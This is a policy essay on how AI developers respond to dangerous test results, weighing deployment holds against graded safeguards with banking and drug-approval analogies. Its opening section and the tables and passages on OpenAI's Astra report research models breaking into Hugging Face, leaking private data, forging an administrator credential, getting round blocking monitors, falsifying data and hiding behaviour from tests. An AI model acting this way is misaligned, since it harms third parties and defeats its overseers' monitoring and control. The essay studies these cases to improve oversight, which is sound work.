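From 10 July the models used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face and look for solutions to a very difficult hacking test called ExploitGym. One of the unreleased research models did most of this. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI discovered what was happening after a security alert on 19 July.

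The finding was as certain as any in this field, because the models had attacked a real company, but the cause was less clear. OpenAI blames cheating habits that training had reinforced, and tasks that agents kept attempting when they should have given up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

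OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the main model involved, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and still had some smaller experimental runs on hold on 1 September. Other small-scale training continued under stricter controls.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale throughout, although Sol agents had copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. A reasonable defence is that the tests had run without many of the protections in customers' versions, and OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in ExploitGym.

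OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", and a significant number of its research workloads were still paused on 18 August. It estimated that its expanded monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the monitor raises a highest-priority alert, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

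OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the investigators had used hindsight to make their monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. They also found that in a separate test, another unreleased model had used key material left by earlier agents to create an administrator's credential for itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release.

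### Astra

OpenAI says that Astra itself played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The worry about Astra was its capability. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A model earns that rating if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
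- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on the standard benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. This was weak evidence because the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one from 2024 that it remembered. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better than Sol on this version and also used two previously unknown flaws.

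Experts also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory, supervising for safety but giving no hints. In 29 hours it broke out of a browser's protections and ran its own code on the computer. The experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

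Results from an outside laboratory, the security company Irregular, were more mixed. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results could have supported a lower rating, since both conditions refer to hardened systems. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' findings and announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

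Most of the response was already in place by then. On 7 August, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. It also added an alignment test that could block a model from internal use. The published frameworks don't attach automatic consequences like this to behavioural findings. OpenAI delayed the release as well.

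OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient on the same day, and released Astra two days later. The suspicion of Critical capability had therefore delayed the release by about four weeks before the formal rating, which added almost no further delay.

OpenAI's case for release relied heavily on comparisons with Sol, which was already on sale. The first row of the table covers misuse by customers, and the other rows cover the model's own behaviour.

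| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
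| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

Some of these gaps probably overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI generated the hacking requests with attacker models tasked with defeating its GPT models, so it expected the older GPT models to do badly. The ExploitGym test used only two planted systems. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to stress that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model behaves reliably elsewhere.

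In the office-work row, Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9% in tests designed to provoke mistakes, close to the office assistant's 3 in 100. Astra took none. Sol's rate also fell to zero when OpenAI gave it the default instructions on when to ask users for confirmation. A company that sees a few deleted logs might therefore prevent many such deletions by requiring the model to ask first, though it would still have to check that the rule works outside the test.

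AISI's results were less comforting. In simulated hacking exercises where the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an outside project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still misbehaved in 2 of 500. These results would be much weaker evidence of real danger if Astra attacked only targets it correctly judged to be simulated, but AISI was still studying whether it did when the model came out. OpenAI published the results in the system card and released the model anyway. It accepted that Astra sometimes misbehaves and relied on the improvement over Sol, on monitoring, and on limits to what most customers could ask for.

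The public version of OpenAI's Astra reviews code and writes patches but refuses more advanced work, such as demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced functions and planned to extend that access through its programme for verified defenders.

OpenAI warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while a task running through a customer's own software would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

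### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and said it had no plans to release the model, which looks like a deployment hold. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), treats it as one, stating that Anthropic would not release the model because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The entry is labeled as AI-generated.

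Anthropic gave a different reason for not releasing Model 2. It told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of its standard research and doesn't intend to release. Anthropic didn't cite safety. Safety may have played some part in private, but there is no good evidence that it did. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in the same report.

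Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data, even though the company's most concrete tests had saturated. Customers lost little by not having the model if it was only an experiment, while Anthropic kept most of the benefit and most of the risk was to its own systems. Counting Model 2 as a deployment hold would make Anthropic look more cautious than the evidence supports.

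### How long the holds lasted

Without Model 2, the cases include five occasions on which a developer held something back.

| What the developer held back | For how long | What continued meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to a Mythos-class Claude model | About two months | Use by partner organisations |
| General release of GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 days | Use by around 20 organisations |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Sales of existing models |
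| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Five to six weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach | Smaller training runs |
| Release of Astra | About four weeks after OpenAI first suspected a Critical rating | Internal work that met the stricter requirements |

All of these holds were partial. The two involving Mythos-class models and Sol only restricted access, since some customers had the models from the start. The other three ended once OpenAI judged that new safeguards were in place. The holds gave OpenAI time to build intermediate safeguards, which it then used to argue for going ahead. With ASL-3, Anthropic had the safeguards ready first and didn't need a hold.

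That makes the choice between a hold and intermediate safeguards less stark than it was for the office-assistant company, which had to pick one after each test. A four-week hold loses far less than an indefinite one and can also reduce leakage afterwards. Anthropic's pause on new advanced models, announced at the end of November, could last longer, but it was only days old in early December.

The companies responded differently to evidence of capability and evidence of bad behaviour. They limited what customers could do with Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Astra because of suspected or confirmed capabilities, and in two of the three cases they did so before they were sure. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs of bad behaviour about seven weeks before the 19 July alert, but the company stopped training only after the models had harmed another company. Astra was released despite AISI's results.

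### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer had responded differently. If terrorists never use Opus 4 to make a weapon, the filters may have stopped them, or the model may never have been capable enough to help. The nearest thing to a comparison is that Anthropic accidentally let about 50,000 contractors use its models unfiltered, apparently without serious misuse. But people who want such weapons are very rare. If one user in a million wanted one, the chance that the contractors included even one such person would be only about 5%.

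The companies chose the tests, set most of the thresholds, interpreted the results and decided when their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's four-week delay may have been the time it took to build the safeguards, or the longest OpenAI was willing to wait before judging them sufficient. The public evidence fits both explanations. It also comes almost entirely from cases that the companies chose to publicise or could not hide, so it could easily omit alarming results that led to no response.

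The alternative is easier to assess in the Hugging Face incident, because the harm happened. If a rule had required OpenAI to stop any training run in which an agent gained unauthorised internet access, a hold could have begun in late May, about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response. Whether such a rule would be worth having depends on how often it would also stop harmless runs, which can't be estimated from a single incident.

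## Do graded rules weaken the commitment to stop?

The expected-loss case for a middle option assumes that a company uses each option only when it is the best one. People who favour deployment holds expect the company to choose the cheapest response the rule allows instead, because it usually has to decide shortly before a launch, with money at stake and a test result that nobody can fully interpret.

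Suppose the office-assistant company's rule calls for "monitoring, restricted access or a hold, as appropriate" after 3 troubling results in 100. The managers could settle on monitoring even if everyone acted in good faith. An engineer would point out that the three prompts were odd, someone from sales would mention a customer who has already signed, and a hold would look excessive beside an option that costs a fifth as much. A rule of "no release above 2 in 100" would leave much less room for these arguments.

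### Clear rules and the pressure to reinterpret them

Outsiders can tell whether a company has released a model more easily than they can tell whether its monitors work. Sometimes the company can't easily tell either, as Anthropic found when its biology filters failed to cover contractors for eleven months. A clear rule also helps staff who want to object. Anthropic widened the channels for reporting breaches of its policy in February 2026, but an employee can report a forbidden release much more confidently than one that rests on a weak argument.

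With a hold rule, the public can see whether a company stopped, but not whether the condition for stopping was met, which is harder to check. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's models had crossed the automated research threshold, even though METR had seen a lot of unpublished data.

Supporters of holds also think that a clear line is harder to reinterpret. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the February 2026 rewrite that removed most of the pause commitment, on these grounds. He objects that no step in the new policy automatically blocks a release. The policy relies on "strong arguments" that risks are under control, and Anthropic itself judges whether those arguments are strong. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself that they are if the release matters enough to it,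 and he wouldn't trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with the same discretion.

The danger might also grow too gradually for anyone to object. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that when Anthropic dropped its fixed thresholds, Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the new emphasis on openness about risk but worried about this "frog-boiling" effect. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and accepts each one if it is at most 10% riskier than the last. The risk could be nearly 1.8 times as high after a year and more than three times as high after two, though no single release looked reckless. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this, but not the comparisons with the previous model that OpenAI relied on heavily when it released Astra.

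But companies can change fixed thresholds too. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. A company under more pressure might have done it, and could still have described its commitment to pause as unchanged.

The pressure can also affect how staff read the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models fell short of the next thresholds, because crossing one could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Still, this is an insider's account of the incentive Williams and Freund describe, and Karnofsky had little to gain by admitting it.

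The illustrative figures used earlier give a rough idea of how much of this pressure a hold can withstand. Take the test that flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, when one model in ten is dangerous. With a hold after every flag and unrestricted release after a pass, the company loses 1.90 units per model. Now suppose staff who dread a hold explain away a share x of the flags, dangerous and safe alike, and the company releases those models without restrictions. The loss becomes

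1.90 + 8.10x

because each explained-away flag saves a hold but may let out a dangerous model. If the rule required only intermediate safeguards after a flag, and staff therefore read every result honestly, the loss would be 3.63. The hold is better as long as staff explain away fewer than about 21% of flags.

With a mediocre test, which flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, the loss is 5.50 + 4.50x under the hold and 5.60 under the safeguards, so the hold is worse once staff explain away just over 2% of flags. Results from a mediocre test are also the easiest to explain away. The comparison somewhat favors the safeguards, since they cost money too and staff would have some reason to avoid them. But it suggests a strict hold needs either a good test or someone outside the company to interpret the results.

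### Does the threat of a hold get safeguards built?

If a company can't sell a model until it has built the safeguards, its engineers have a strong reason to start early. Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit the old policy with this effect on the ASL-3 filters against biological and chemical weapons. Making a model resist jailbreaks took work from many teams, most of which had other priorities, including the engineers who ran the production systems and the people who handled customers' complaints. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made the model as robust without something very much like the policy.

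The threat was much less effective at the next level. People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He said the urgency behind the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

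People also have to believe the threat, so a small penalty that is certain can motivate them more than a large one they doubt will happen. Suppose a hold is a penalty of 10 units, but the office-assistant company's engineers think there is only a 10% chance that management would impose it. The expected penalty for finishing the safeguards late is then 1 unit, so a certain penalty of 2 units would motivate them more.

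Karnofsky hopes that public goals can replace much of the old threat. Under version 3.0, a team that misses a goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and may suffer in performance reviews. There is some early evidence that this works. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run between April and September.

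That is a real achievement, although Anthropic chose the goal, graded the result, and didn't have to delay a product to meet it. A soft goal is harder to keep when a model is ready before its safeguard.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks the threat of a hold is useful when it applies to everyone. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to two kinds of law, one limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research and one blocking new models until the matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it would reward companies for building safer technology, which is the traditional argument for a hold. Anthropic mainly objects to being the only company bound by one.

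### Had Anthropic promised to stop?

The dispute over version 3.0 is partly about what the earlier versions meant. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the earlier versions made an exception for reckless rivals. But some employees had described the policy in much stronger terms. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast.

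Hubinger has since explained that the policy made clear where the lines were but did not commit Anthropic to never moving them. That is a fair reading of the document, but it leaves little of the commitment. If a company can move a line whenever it is about to cross it, outsiders learn very little about whether the company will stop from knowing exactly where the line is.

Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for changing commitments that people had relied on. Some made career decisions because of them, and Anthropic used them to answer critics and recruit people who worried about safety. Mowshowitz thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision. But Mowshowitz doesn't argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would, and gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking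 its word later.

Outsiders can do little but get angry when a company breaks a voluntary commitment, so the prospect of that anger is also what enforces it. Karnofsky sees this prospect as a reason to make fewer rigid promises, because it makes people afraid to fix bad policies. Mowshowitz replies that without it, nothing holds the company to its word. They agree on most of the facts here but differ on whether Anthropic is more likely to go wrong by keeping a bad rule or by abandoning a good one.

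Karnofsky has a good argument on the first danger. Anthropic wrote its original rules when it knew little about the models they would apply to, and a pause at the wrong moment could achieve very little. A company that stopped on ambiguous test results would probably look alarmist and lose customers and staff to competitors. Karnofsky has a private document describing circumstances in which a pause by one company would make sense, but isn't confident of turning them into a reliable rule.

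But flexible judgment has the same weakness. If nobody can say in advance when stopping would be right, outsiders can't tell afterwards whether the company should have stopped. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary flexibility and pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay to Mythos and its strict biology filters. That record is evidence of good intentions, but it may not predict what Anthropic will do when stopping costs far more.

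Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three realistic choices. It could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind other developers. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception for reckless rivals, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Their first reaction was negative, but they prefer the last option because they already thought a pause unlikely and would rather have an honest policy than one the company won't follow.

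Williams and Freund still see real losses. By pausing, Anthropic would have shown the world that it considered the danger serious, in a way that publishing a report can't. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding its new reports. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have bound itself to less demanding commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. Neither commitment would have put it far behind its rivals, so the danger of falling behind can't explain why it made neither.

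The old commitment had also weakened before 2026. In the first version of the policy, the company promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues found that this promise had gone by March 2025, which concerned them because no other framework they reviewed had contained anything like it. A company that has promised its investors and suppliers a steady flow of new models will find it much harder to impose a hold, however clear the rule is.

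Collman and colleagues mainly object that frameworks put too much confidence in tests. This objection predates the dispute and applies to holds as much as to tiers, since a company can obey a strict limit and still release a dangerous model that passed its tests. They would rather have developers estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, and stop when it exceeds the benefits. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. For frontier AI, though, the estimate would be so uncertain that a company could easily argue for a lower one. The proposal makes overconfidence easier to see, but it doesn't remove the pressure on whoever makes the estimate to keep it low.

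Rewriting the policy took a year from when Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, which counts in favour of written rules. If Anthropic had been free to change the policy whenever it liked, the rewrite would have been quick. Even a rule that a company can rewrite may slow it down enough for objections to reach the people in charge, whereas a case-by-case decision two weeks before a launch would not.

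### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after it dropped the commitment, Anthropic delayed some of its work anyway, as Amodei describes in his essay of 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Johnson quotes him on a separate step, a pause in the general release of new frontier models because the filters against misuse weren't yet good enough. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one model while it kept testing and strengthened its monitoring.

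According to Amodei, no incident prompted the training delay, and the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This is evidence that a company may hold something back even without a binding rule, contrary to the most cynical view. It is weaker evidence that discretion can replace a rule. Anthropic chose the standard for stopping, when to stop and for how long, so nobody can say whether it stopped when it should have. Amodei still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the old one, which applied when the company reached a threshold without the right safeguards.

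Mowshowitz promised in the spring to admit error publicly if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is unclear whether this six-week pause qualifies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. If investors don't punish a short delay, the commercial case against promising one is weaker than developers tend to assume.

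Public pressure may also have contributed to the delay. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, a public statement that it was not a safe AI lab, and several prominent safety researchers who had broken with it. Amodei presents the delay as the company's own initiative, but if the pressure did contribute, public anger was part of the enforcement, as Mowshowitz's account predicts.

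### Binding tiers in American banking

A graded rule doesn't have to let the people it restricts choose the tier. The United States has had a binding graded rule for banks, called prompt corrective action, since the early 1990s. Congress created it after the 1980s, when regulators did roughly what critics of tiers fear and let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many lost still more money, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

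The rule depends mainly on a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. The table gives two of the ratios regulators use and the main consequences. A bank qualifies for a category only if it meets every ratio for that category.

| Category | Capital relative to risk-weighted assets | Capital relative to total assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
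| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and stop paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or new management, and limit executives' pay |
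| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must normally take control within 90 days |

The last step is effectively a hold, since the owners lose control of the bank. Regulators can delay this step, but they have to document why another course would be better, and the agency that insures deposits has to agree. They can also treat a bank more strictly than its ratios require if it is run unsafely. This makes it easier for them to be stricter than the rules than to be more lenient. When a failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, an inspector general has to investigate what the regulator did.

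The system did badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that hadn't gone through the process.

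GAO mainly blamed the use of capital as the trigger. Bad loans, falling earnings and poor management usually appear well before capital falls, so by the time a bank reached the lower categories it was often beyond rescue. Suppose a bank reports assets of $100 million and debts of $98 million, which puts its capital right at the 2% line. If those assets turn out to be worth only $80 million, closing the bank that day still leaves $18 million of debt uncovered. GAO found that measures of earnings, asset quality and liquidity helped to predict failures, and recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Regulators had the power to act before a bank hit the capital triggers, and had often noticed the problems, but they didn't use that power consistently.

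That last finding supports the case for mandatory consequences, since regulators were often slow when the rule left them a choice. But the mandatory part of the rule didn't prevent the losses either, because it took effect too late.

People can also get around a numerical limit. In May 2008, the parent company of IndyMac, a large California savings bank, put $18 million into the bank. The regulator let IndyMac count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top category for that quarter. The money did almost nothing to make IndyMac safer. It failed in July, and the Treasury's inspector general put the cost to the insurance fund at about $10.7 billion. A developer could do something similar by rerunning a test until the model scored just below its limit.

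Washington Mutual was still well capitalised on paper when it failed, and so was Silicon Valley Bank at the end of 2022, a few months before its depositors fled. The capital tiers therefore never triggered restrictions on either bank. Graded AI safeguards could fail in the same way if a dangerous model passed its tests.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, and most of the differences suggest that tiers would be harder to run for AI than for banks. Detailed accounting rules define a bank's capital, but developers don't agree on how to measure a model's tendency to deceive. Developers also mostly interpret their own tests and decide their own response, whereas government examiners can inspect a bank's books and close the bank. An insurance fund can repay depositors after a bank fails, but no fund could undo a catastrophe. Finally, bank regulators have learned from hundreds of failures, and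 there have been only a handful of frontier AI incidents to learn from.

An AI trigger could also come earlier than a bank's when it is based on capabilities. Bank capital tends to lag behind the trouble, but a developer can set a capability threshold below the level of real danger, as Anthropic did for automated research. A response to bad behaviour is more likely to come late, as with bad loans. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, but the response came only after the damage.

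### Early permission in American medicine

Accelerated approval, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in 1992, is closer to releasing a model on condition that the developer investigates it. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a tumour shrinking, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If the trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

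Many patients have gained from this. In a review of the first 25 years of cancer approvals, Beaver and colleagues (2018) at the FDA found that companies had confirmed the benefit of 51 of 93 uses, after a median of 3.4 years. If the rule had required the final evidence first, patients would have waited roughly that much longer for those drugs.

But once a company is selling a drug, it has less reason to hurry the trial that might end the sales. In September 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. A few trials were more than five years late, and one was nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with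 overdue trials.

A finished trial often doesn't settle the question either. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had given regular approval to 29, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still pending. Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. So the FDA made some approvals permanent without evidence of either, which means the condition was less strict in practice than it sounds. Some of those drugs may still help patients, for instance by slowing tumour growth.

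Withdrawal can also be slow after a trial finds no benefit. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. A large trial that was supposed to decide the drug's future found no benefit, and its results were published in 2019. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the FDA removed the drug only in April 2023. Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for more than three years after the results were published.

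Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up withdrawal. Both changes tighten the graded rule without replacing it with a ban. They also address the commitment problem, because a company that has already recruited patients can't easily delay starting its trial, and a quicker withdrawal procedure leaves it less to gain from a long dispute.

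The analogy to AI is weakest on who bears the risk. A patient with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a doubtful drug, and a doctor can explain the odds, but the people whom an AI-assisted cyberattack would harm haven't agreed to the risk. The uncertainty also differs, because the FDA has usually seen fairly good evidence on short-term safety and is unsure how much the drug helps, whereas an AI developer generally knows that customers will find its model useful and is unsure how much harm it will do.

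An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes, which is an advantage over a drug company, but it has far less time to learn whether it should. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with version 5.2 by November. If investigating a worrying result had taken 3.4 years, as was typical for cancer drugs, the answer would have come long after customers had moved to newer models.

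## How can a written rule combine graded steps with a hold?

A company can use a graded response and still commit itself to stopping, provided the rule states in advance when the milder measures run out. The office-assistant company could write six clauses:

1. Every model the company releases has the minimum safeguards, even if it passed all its tests.
2. Staff check the validity of each test. A failed check cancels the pass and triggers an investigation.
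3. A named officer outside the product team decides what happens next and gives written reasons.
4. The officer has 45 days to complete the investigation. Until then, only a small group of early customers may use the model.
5. If the question is still open after 45 days, a deployment hold starts automatically.
6. Nobody may lift the hold or relax a safeguard without new evidence from a method that doesn't share the first test's weakness.

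### The reasons for the clauses

Minimum safeguards protect people from dangerous models that the test misses. On the illustrative figures used earlier, they are worth having once the chance of a bad test exceeds about 31%. At least one safeguard, such as a limit on which files the assistant can open, should work without anyone recognising bad behaviour, because a model that hides bad behaviour from a test may also hide it from a monitor.

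The rule includes a validity check because most existing rules respond only when a test finds something, and a model that recognises the test can keep it from finding anything. The hard part is choosing what to measure. Staff can easily count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but a company that wanted to avoid delays from failed checks could train the model not to mention tests. The model would then pass the check while being just as aware of tests as before. It would be better to compare the model's behaviour on the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and never to train the model on the check itself.

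Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research carefully analyse whether AI systems could have manipulated much of the key safety evidence. But this is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

The officer needs some independence from the launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about development and deployment, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. Staff can also complain to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. But the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, who is also responsible for sales. The policy is stricter about outside reviewers, who comment on the company's reports but don't make decisions. They must have no financial interest in the company and must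 know how evaluations can mislead.

An outside decision-maker would be more independent, though someone would still have to choose and pay that person. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. The Decoder describes Anthropic's proposal for a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one.

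The 45-day deadline is a compromise. AISI needed about two months to resume most of its hacking tests, so 45 days will sometimes be too short. But Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 after about five months, and 45 days is 30% of that. With a much longer deadline, the answer might not come until customers were moving to the next model.

The automatic hold is harder to justify. After a failed validity check, the company knows no more than it did before the test, so the chance that the model is dangerous is back at 10%. The company loses 5 units on average with working safeguards and 10 with a hold, so each hold appears to waste 5 units.

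The clause can still be worthwhile if it gets investigations finished. Suppose a finished investigation always reveals whether the model is dangerous. The company then holds the dangerous models and releases the safe ones with minimum safeguards, which loses 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units on average. If u is the share of investigations that miss the deadline when a hold is threatened, and v is the share that would miss it otherwise, the clause lowers the average loss when

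7.2u < 2.2v

If every investigation would otherwise miss the deadline, the threat has to get about 69% of them finished on time. If half would have finished on time anyway, it has to raise the share finished on time from half to about 85%.

The hold is easier to defend when the safeguards are weak or the stakes are high. If leakage is 0.9 because the model hides from both the test and the monitor, the loss is 11 units with safeguards and 10 with a hold, even without the effect on investigations. If a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm, the loss is 32 units with working safeguards and still 10 with a hold. A company could therefore reserve the automatic hold for serious dangers. If the worst risk is deleted logs that it can restore from backups, it could stop adding customers instead.

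The clause must also state which activities the hold stops. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and a hold on customer access alone wouldn't have prevented that. If the company wants to allow extensions, it could copy the American banking rule that requires regulators who delay closing a bank to document their reasons and get a second agency to agree.

The rule could instead let a developer release its model if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. That would protect companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but the models that are hardest to evaluate would be the most likely to be released before their evaluations were finished.

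The last clause stops the company from rerunning a flawed test until it gets a good result. It also requires the evidence to come first. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards in a Risk Report and explain the change afterwards, usually in the next report. It is still supposed to try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase the risk.

### Who must prove what when a test is invalid?

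If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous before it can stop a release, an invalid test leaves it without evidence and the model goes on sale, so the developer benefits from weak tests. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, an invalid test delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

On the illustrative figures, unrestricted release and a hold lose the same amount for the office assistant, so neither burden of proof is better. But when a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm, release loses ten times as much as a hold. The developer should therefore have to prove more as the stakes rise. It might be enough to show that the safeguards work if the risk is deleted logs, but the developer should have to show that release is safe if the model could help to make a biological weapon.

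A strict version of that burden could amount to a permanent hold, because nobody can currently prove that a very capable model is well aligned. METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models even with access to an internal report.

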